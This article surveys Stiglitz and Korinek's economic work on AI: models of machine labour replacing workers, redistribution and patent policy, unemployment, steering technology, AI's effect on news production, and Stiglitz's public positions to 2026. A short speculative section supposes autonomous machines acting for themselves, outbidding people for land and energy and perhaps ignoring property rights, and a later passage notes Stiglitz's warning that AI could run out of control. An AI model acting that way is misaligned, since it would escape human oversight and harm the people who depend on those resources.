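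Third, redistribution may cost too much. Suppose an invention brings innovators 20 dollars and costs workers 15. If 80 cents of each dollar of tax reaches the workers, innovators can compensate them by paying 18.75 dollars in tax and keep 1.25. If only 70 cents reaches them, innovators would have to pay 21.43 dollars, more than they gained, so someone must lose. Korinek and Stiglitz think the first case is more likely when governments can also change patent rules and competition law, but they do not rule out the second.

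The fourth observation is that when markets work badly, an invention can leave everyone worse off even if redistribution is free. Their main example is the farm crisis of the 1920s and 1930s. Another comes from a 1984 paper by David Newbery and Stiglitz on trade between countries whose farmers cannot insure their crops. Without trade, a bad harvest raises the local price, which steadies farmers' incomes. Cheap transport removes that protection, and both countries can end up poorer.

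No theorem guarantees that the innovations most profitable for firms are good for society. High-frequency traders, for instance, spend heavily to act a fraction of a second before their rivals, and much of their gain is others' loss. Korinek and Stiglitz did not think this problem would apply to most innovation in AI, but they later built on the point in arguing for steering technological progress.

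All five observations are about broad groups such as workers and entrepreneurs. If every individual counts separately, almost no invention is a Pareto improvement, because nearly every invention puts some competitor out of business.

### A model of machine labour

Korinek and Stiglitz identify two ways in which innovation increases inequality, one of which is the economic rent that innovators earn when patents, rare skills or an early lead protect them from competition. Even where anyone can try to innovate, a few people win huge sums and most get little. The paper suggests strengthening competition policy, doing more public research whose returns stay with the public, and giving workers shares in companies.

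The second is a change in wages and in the prices of other things firms need for production. To study it, Korinek and Stiglitz assume a worker-replacing technology, machines that do the same work as people and so compete with them directly. Output depends on capital, K, and on the sum of human labour, L, and machine labour, M. In a competitive market, people and machines earn the same wage, equal to what one more unit of labour adds to output.

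In an illustration that does not come from the paper, output is K^(1/3) × (L+M)^(2/3), and K and L are both 100.

| Case | Output | Human wages | Machine earnings | Income from capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100.0 | 66.7 | 0 | 33.3 |
| 20 units of machine labour | 112.9 | 62.7 | 12.5 | 37.6 |
| The same, once capital has grown to 120 | 120.0 | 66.7 | 13.3 | 40.0 |
| AI makes each person 20% more productive | 112.9 | 75.3 | 0 | 37.6 |

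Adding 20 units of machine labour raises output by 12.9% and cuts human wages by 5.9%. Labour becomes more plentiful relative to capital, so income moves from workers to the owners of capital. Korinek and Stiglitz prove that with each small addition of machine labour, existing workers, human and machine, together lose exactly what capital gains. In this example people lose 3.9 and capital gains 4.3, and the difference is lost by the machines already in use. The owners of capital did nothing to earn this gain, and could compensate the workers in full and still be better off.

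The last row shows how much the results depend on the assumption that AI replaces people. If AI instead makes each worker 20% more productive, output and human wages both rise by 12.9%. Korinek and Stiglitz knew that some people expected AI to help workers in this way and preferred to call it "intelligence-assisting" innovation. They agreed that AI would help in some jobs, such as applying AI itself, but thought it more likely on the whole to substitute for labour.

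Other contributors to the conference book were more hopeful. Agrawal and colleagues report that Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo expected automation to be offset by new tasks that people do better than machines. James Bessen pointed out that employment in textiles, steel and car-making grew strongly during earlier automation because cheaper products sold in much larger numbers.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Worker-Replacing Technological Change and Income Distribution*, slides for a February 2018 conference, Korinek and Stiglitz (2018) explain why the past might be a poor guide. Earlier machines left thinking to people, but machines with general intelligence could take over that work too. They add that "we are clearly not there yet". Bessen's evidence is good for technologies that leave people something to do, but it cannot show what happens if machines can also do the new tasks and meet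 the extra demand.

### Who gains in the long run

The fall in wages may be temporary. Machine labour makes capital more profitable, so investors build more of it, and in the third row of the table wages have returned to their original level. People's share of output has still fallen from 67% to 56%, and it approaches zero as machine labour increases. Korinek and Stiglitz thought this would not be too bad for workers who care only about what they can buy.

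The outcome is worse if production also needs something that nobody can make more of, such as land. If the same formula has 100 units of land in place of capital, and machines become so cheap that firms add 700 units of machine labour, output rises from 100 to 400. Human wages fall from 66.7 to 33.3, while rent on the land rises from 33.3 to 133.3. The remaining 233.3 pays for the machines. If the machine makers compete, they only cover their costs, so the whole net gain goes to landowners.

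That also makes the gain easy to tax. A tax of 33.3 on landowners would restore workers' income and leave the owners with three times what they started with. Landowners cannot respond by producing less land, so the tax does not reduce output. Workers might need help even if their wages held up, because richer people could outbid them for housing near city centres.

A tax on windfalls from existing capital is harder to design. It does no damage if it applies only to capital that people have already built, but the government has to tell old capital from new, and investors who expect another such tax will build less.

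Korinek and Stiglitz also ask what a government can do if it cannot transfer money directly from innovators to workers. A longer patent gives firms more reason to develop machine labour, but it delays the competition that lowers prices for consumers. They show that a government can allow some patent protection and use a tax on capital to make up what workers lose, provided the tax does not drive away too much capital. In the second row of the table, a tax of about 10% on income from capital would be enough if the amount of capital stayed the same. If capital left, wages would fall further and the tax would have to be higher. In general, the best combination for workers still includes some innovation.

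In the model, firms also save less by replacing workers as labour's share of costs falls, and they have more reason to economise on capital or land. This change in incentives can slow automation, but Korinek and Stiglitz warn that it may come too late to stop machines from replacing people.

### Two causes of unemployment

In the analysis so far, everyone who wants a job has one. Korinek and Stiglitz reject the idea that an economy has a fixed number of jobs, but they give two reasons why AI could cause unemployment.

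Wages may not fall when the demand for labour does. Under efficiency wages, employers fear that a pay cut will lead to shirking, especially if workers see that the owners are getting rich and could afford to pay more. In an extreme case, a person's work becomes worth less than the cost of staying alive. Employers will not hire at a wage that low, because workers who cannot feed themselves cannot do the job. Stiglitz had described this problem in poor countries in 1976.

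Unemployment can also rise because jobs disappear faster than people find new ones. For example, if 1% of workers lose their jobs each month and 20% of the unemployed find work, unemployment settles at about 4.8%. If job losses double to 2% a month, it rises to about 9.1%, even though the unemployed find work as quickly as before. It will rise further if the unemployed first have to learn new skills and cannot borrow to pay for training.

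Korinek and Stiglitz favour subsidising jobs over a universal basic income if people value work for its own sake. They are not sure that people do, since most retired people live meaningful lives without a job.

### Superhuman intelligence

The paper ends with a section on superhuman intelligence that Korinek and Stiglitz describe as speculative. In one scenario, people buy technology that makes them more intelligent. The rich would compete to stay ahead of one another, leaving everyone else behind unless governments widened access, as some do with health care.

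In the other scenario, machines act on their own behalf. The argument follows Thomas Malthus, who wrote in 1798 that population grows until people have barely enough to live on. Machines need energy and materials, and they keep getting cheaper to make, while human biology hardly changes. At first people would benefit from trading with such productive machines. As the machines multiplied, they would bid up the price of land and energy until people could no longer afford enough of either. The human population could fall without famine if people decided they could not afford to raise children.

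Korinek and Stiglitz doubt that anyone could stop AI at the right point. They suggest either banning people from selling their land and other scarce resources to machines, which would create a kind of human "reservation", or guaranteeing people an income that rises with resource prices. They concede that these measures work only if the machines respect property rights. The earlier tax argument has the same limit, because it assumes that a human government can still tax whoever owns the land.

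### Tyler Cowen's response

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, was the discussant at the conference. In *Neglected Open Questions in the Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), he raised other questions instead of going through the model.

Cowen argued that cheaper goods may make up for some of the income workers lose. The model partly accounts for this because it measures wages by what they can buy, but it has only one product. Workers could do better than in the model if AI cuts the price of things they buy most, such as education, and worse if they spend most of their money on housing. Cowen agreed that land and energy could become the scarce resources and proposed giving everyone some land or shares in a national investment fund.

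He thought the largest losses might fall on poor countries. Japan and South Korea industrialised with the help of cheap labour, but cheap labour will attract few factories if they need hardly any workers. The tax remedy is harder to use here, because the landowners who gain and the workers who lose may live in different countries, and voters are much less willing to pay for foreign aid than for help at home.

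Cowen also doubted that democracy would survive if most national income passed through the government. He pointed to Brunei and Qatar, where citizens receive a lot of oil and gas money from the state and foreigners do much of the work. Both are stable monarchies, and he suspected that their rulers use the money partly to buy off opponents. Norway also has oil, but it would be rich without it and has a middle class that does not depend on the state. Korinek and Stiglitz had left politics out of their paper, saying it might be an even harder question than the economics.

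## Later work and public positions on AI, 2020 to December 2026

In *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2021) turn to poor countries, where Cowen expected the largest losses. They warn that AI could reverse much of what developing countries gained over half a century from joining the world economy. Like Cowen, they argue that labour-saving technology makes cheap workers less of an advantage.

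Suppose a shirt takes one hour to sew in a rich country, where wages are $20 an hour, and two hours in a poor one, where they are $2 an hour. With $1 for shipping, the imported shirt costs $5. If a machine near the customers can make the shirt for $4, the foreign factory has to cut wages to $1.50 an hour to match that price. Customers save a dollar on each shirt, and if the factory stays open, that dollar comes out of its workers' pay.

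Countries that export raw materials face a similar risk if AI helps firms use less oil or copper. AI also tends to produce winner-takes-all markets. A program that is expensive to develop and cheap to copy can serve the whole world, and the profits go to the few countries where the leading firms are based. A poor country cannot easily tax those profits, so Korinek and Stiglitz propose changes to global economic governance as well as national policies.

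The paper describes a danger but does not measure its size. In a summary for general readers, *Artificial Intelligence Could Mean Large Increases in Prosperity*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2021) say only that there is "no guarantee" that poor countries will keep gaining from new technology. They also think these countries could benefit from AI under the right policies. They returned to the subject in *Technological Progress, Artificial Intelligence, and Inclusive Growth* (Korinek, Schindler and Stiglitz, 2021). The IMF, Stiglitz's old opponent, published it with the usual notice that the views were not necessarily the Fund's own.

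### Steering technological progress

The 2017 paper mostly dealt with how to compensate people whom AI makes poorer. In a draft of August 2021, *Steering Technological Progress*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2021) asked when a government should try to influence which technologies firms develop. Their main condition is that the government cannot redistribute income cheaply. If it could, it would do better to let firms choose the most productive technology and then share out the proceeds.

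One of their models illustrates the trade-off. Making a product takes many tasks, each of which either machines or people can do, and workers' share of income equals the share of tasks they do. The figures below are for a model economy with 50 units each of labour and capital.

| Tasks done by machines | Output | Workers' income | Owners' income | Workers' gain per dollar owners lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
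| 50% | 100.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | – |
| 49% | 99.98 | 50.99 | 48.99 | $0.98 |
| 40% | 98.0 | 58.8 | 39.2 | $0.82 |
| 30% | 92.1 | 64.5 | 27.6 | $0.65 |

Without intervention, firms would automate half the tasks, because that gives the highest output. Automating slightly fewer would barely reduce output, but each further cut would reduce it more. If 80 cents of every dollar of tax reached workers, taxing the owners would be slightly worse than cutting automation to 40% of tasks and clearly better than cutting it to 30%.

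The latest version, *Steering Technological Progress* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2026), gives more attention to the limits of the idea. Steering is worth more where the social safety net works badly. As machines make labour less valuable, the benefits of steering first rise and then fall. As they fall, redistribution becomes the better policy, and steering should aim more at human well-being than at workers' productivity.

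As an example of the choice, the two compare navigation systems with autonomous vehicles. Navigation systems let people who do not know a city work there as drivers, while autonomous vehicles may replace drivers.

Helping workers do more does not always raise their pay. Ride-hailing apps let drivers spend less time looking for passengers, so the same drivers can offer more rides. If passengers do not want many more rides, fares and earnings fall, and Korinek and Stiglitz think this happened. In their model, when labour and capital are poor substitutes, a government that wants higher wages should favour innovations that make capital more productive. Stiglitz used the same reasoning in his 2014 paper, where a factory with more productive workers needed fewer of them.

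Firms may also choose a technology because it makes workers easy to replace. In fast food, for example, standardised procedures mean that almost anyone can do the job, so nobody can bargain for much more pay. In such cases, steering technology could raise both output and wages, because firms sometimes give up efficiency to weaken their workers' bargaining position.

The proposals include lower taxes on labour, public research grants that take account of jobs, and a say for works councils in what their companies install. In the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Steering AI to Enhance Jobs and Prepare for Future Transformation*, Korinek describes steering as a way to give governments time to prepare for an economy in which work may no longer provide most people's income.

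### Can governments choose technologies?

Critics doubt that governments know enough to steer AI. *The Mirage of Pro-Worker AI via Public Policy*, from AEI, a free-market think tank in Washington, applies the Austrian school's objection to planners who try to pick winning technologies and foresee their effects. It also asks which market failure steering is supposed to correct. A polluting factory does not pay for the harm it causes, but it is less obvious what is wrong with the price of AI.

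The Economic Innovation Group's *AI: To Steer or Not To Steer* adds that funding research, which governments have often done well, is a different task. Officials who fund a vaccine do not have to predict how it will affect demand for labour.

In Korinek and Stiglitz's basic model, the market outcome is already Pareto efficient, so the argument for steering technological progress rests on fairness, and steering leaves the owners of capital worse off. Elsewhere in the paper they identify market failures, such as employers' power over wages and firms' neglect of whether people find their work meaningful. But these failures give reasons to correct particular problems, and the remedy for employers' power might be competition policy.

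Korinek and Stiglitz accept that the most fundamental innovations are the hardest to predict, but argue that people often have a fair idea of who will gain and who will lose. They add that inventors may know this even if officials do not, and that a government can promise in advance to act once the effects are clear.

Their ride-hailing example shows how hard the prediction can be, because whether the apps help drivers depends on how many more rides people take when fares fall. A tax on a particular kind of software would require such a forecast, but lower taxes on labour would not, because they make replacing any worker less attractive and leave the choice of technology to firms. In *Distorted Innovation* (2023), Daron Acemoglu also takes a middle position. He acknowledges that many attempts to pick winners have failed but does not conclude that the market chooses the right direction.

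### Data and market power

Stiglitz's work on information also led him to study digital technology. In *The Revolution of Information Economics*, Stiglitz (2017) surveyed nearly half a century of research and asked what new technology meant for competition, privacy and transparency. He stressed that gaps in information are partly people's own doing and create opportunities for exploitation.

In the 1976 insurance model, customers knew more than the company did. A company with enough data can reverse this. Suppose an item costs 40 to supply, and one customer would pay 90 for it and another 70. A seller who cannot tell them apart earns the most by charging both 70, so the first customer keeps a benefit of 20. A seller who can tell them apart charges 90 and 70 and takes that 20. Output is the same, and the extra profit is an economic rent of the kind Stiglitz described in his work on inequality.

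Better data can also help customers, for example by letting an insurer offer low-risk people full cover. A privacy rule that prevents harmful uses of data may therefore also prevent uses like this.

### Who pays for the news?

Stiglitz's main work on AI and information is with Màxim Ventura-Bolet, a doctoral student at Columbia. In *The impact of AI and digital platforms on the information ecosystem*, Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet (2025) start from the fact that news is hard to charge for, because people who read a story pass it on to others for free. Advertising used to partly solve this problem. Newspapers paid reporters to gather news, the stories attracted readers, and advertisers paid to reach those readers.

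When an AI system summarises a news story, people can get the facts without visiting the newspaper's site. The newspaper still pays for the reporting but earns less from it, so it does less reporting, and eventually the AI has less to summarise. Search engines had already taken some of this income, but they usually named the source and sent it some readers. Stiglitz told Fortune (2026) that the paper extends to AI the argument he and Grossman made in 1980, that if share prices revealed everything, nobody would have a reason to do research.

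The model also explains why the decline could become sudden. Reporters need existing knowledge to find new facts, so a smaller stock of information makes new information more expensive to produce. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet draw one diagram in which the share of people's searching and reading time that bypasses news producers rises from 20% to 40%. With their numbers, the long-run stock of information falls by about 19%. If the share rose above about 50%, the stock would shrink to nothing. The numbers are illustrative and not estimated from data, so the 50% threshold is not a forecast.

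AI also makes existing information easier to find and use, and this benefit comes before any decline in the stock of information. Suppose people can use half of a stock of 100 units. If AI raises that share to 70%, they can use 70 units instead of 50. If the stock later shrinks to 65 units, they can use only 45.5, which is less than they could use before AI. If the stock shrinks less, they may remain better off.

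More accurate AI could make the problem worse, because its mistakes now give people a reason to check the original source. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet think a collapse would require only AI that is good enough at summarising what others have found, even if it is not very advanced.

Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet then add false news, which is cheaper to produce than true news and which only some readers can recognise. Suppose, in the simplest version of the model, that half of all readers can spot a lie, and that the earlier numbers still hold where they apply. Producers publish no lies as long as a lie costs at least half as much as a true story. If a lie costs 45% as much, a third of new information is false, and at 40% more than half is. They are confident that AI makes lying cheaper, but less sure whether it makes lies harder to detect, since readers can use AI too.

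The model leaves out subscriptions and the value of a good reputation, both of which would help some newspapers survive. The paper cites mixed evidence on earlier technology. In some studies news aggregators increased visits to publishers, but in other cases readers stopped at the summary. A single AI company would have a reason to leave newspapers enough traffic to keep producing, whereas competing companies might each take what they could. This is in tension with Stiglitz's usual support for more competition.

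Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet want copyright law to consider how using news affects its production, and they want companies to be held accountable for false information they spread. They criticise American courts for extending fair use, the rule that allows some copying without permission, to cases it was not designed for. Their newspaper article *AI and the Future of Humanity's Knowledge* (2026) widened the argument to include the books, magazines and expert websites that people once consulted.

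### Public positions, 2025–2026

In *AI, The Information Ecosystem, and the Economy*, slides for a talk at Peking University in March 2025, Stiglitz (2025) questioned how many social problems AI would solve. American life expectancy had fallen despite enormous spending on medicine, and he did not think a lack of knowledge was the cause.

A month later he signed *Not For Private Gain*, an open letter asking the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop OpenAI's planned restructuring. OpenAI had begun as a nonprofit, and the nonprofit controlled the company that built its AI and limited what investors could earn. The signatories argued that the plan, which would have ended that control, would remove the public's protection just as the technology became more powerful. In May OpenAI said the nonprofit would keep control. In October it completed a revised restructuring that removed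 the limit on investors' returns.

South Africa, which held the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2025, asked Stiglitz to chair a committee of experts on global inequality. The committee reported in November that the richest 1% had captured 41% of new wealth since 2000, while the poorer half of the world had captured 1%. It mainly proposed an international panel on inequality, modelled on the one that assesses climate research. The report covered inequality from all causes.

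In 2026 Stiglitz supported a manifesto in Paris that called for entrusting AI to nonprofits. This proposal goes well beyond the OpenAI letter, which defended the structure of one organisation. Nonprofit ownership could keep the rents from AI out of private hands, but it would not by itself protect wages, because a machine competes with workers in the same way no matter who owns it.

Stiglitz has warned of an AI investment bubble. In September 2026, the Turkish newspaper Dünya reported in *Stiglitz Warns of an AI Bubble* (Oral, 2026) that he thought the investment boom was supporting the economy for now. He forecast that if profits disappointed, investors would lose money, unemployment would rise and inequality would get worse.

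He was more definite in December, in *Professor Stiglitz on the Challenges of 2027* (Hida, 2026), an interview for the Japanese magazine Toyo Keizai. He said the bubble would very likely burst, and that governments already have large debts and would hesitate to spend enough to restore full employment. He also cited estimates that data centres and other AI infrastructure had provided a third to a half of American growth in 2025. Those estimates may be too high if they count imported chips and servers, which add nothing to American output.

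In the same interview, Stiglitz made his broadest case for regulation. He said that AI could run out of control and needed safety rules, and he expected self-regulation to fail as it had in finance. He also wanted limits on the market power of large technology companies because he thought it increased inequality and gave them the money to buy political influence. He complained that data centres do not pay for all their noise and pollution, and that the public may have to pay for new power stations if the centres fail.

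*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) raises a difficulty for the proposal on market power. It models an AI monopolist whose higher prices slow the spread of the technology. In their model, workers whom AI can replace lose less under the monopoly than under competition. Competition creates more total income, but these workers benefit only if some of it is redistributed to them.

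### Machines that replace workers

Stiglitz's proposals have changed more since 2017 than his view of what AI does to work. He still thinks AI is more likely to replace people than to assist them. But by 2021 he and Korinek had moved from proposals on taxes, patents and transfers to proposals for influencing what firms develop. In 2017 they had called their section on machines that act on their own behalf speculative, but by December 2026 Stiglitz was treating loss of control as a reason for regulation now.

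One recent measure supports that expectation for work done on a computer. Mazeika and colleagues gave AI agents real paid freelance projects in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025) and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3%.

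The index does not measure how many freelancers lose work or what happens to their pay. These depend partly on the cost of a failed AI attempt. Suppose a freelancer charges 100 for a project, an AI attempt costs 5, and checking the result costs 20. At a success rate of 2.5%, a client who tries AI first and hires a freelancer when it fails pays 122.5 on average, so AI is not worth trying. At 41.3%, the average falls to 83.7. Freelancers then get about 41% fewer jobs from the same number of projects, and the number of projects would have to rise by about 70% to offset this. Some freelancers might find work checking the AI's results.

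Whether demand grows that much depends on the product. In *AI and Shared Prosperity*, Klinova and Korinek (2021) point out that when delivery gets cheaper, people buy few extra groceries but may order many more deliveries. New kinds of work can also replace the old, though not always for the same people or in the same place.

In Jackson and Kanik's model, wages fall for workers AI replaces, rise in line with the economy for workers it does not replace, such as nurses and managers, and rise faster for people who build AI. The model assumes that wages adjust until everyone has a job. Stiglitz has argued since the 1980s that employers pay efficiency wages and will not cut them. If so, some of the workers AI replaces would become unemployed instead of taking lower pay.
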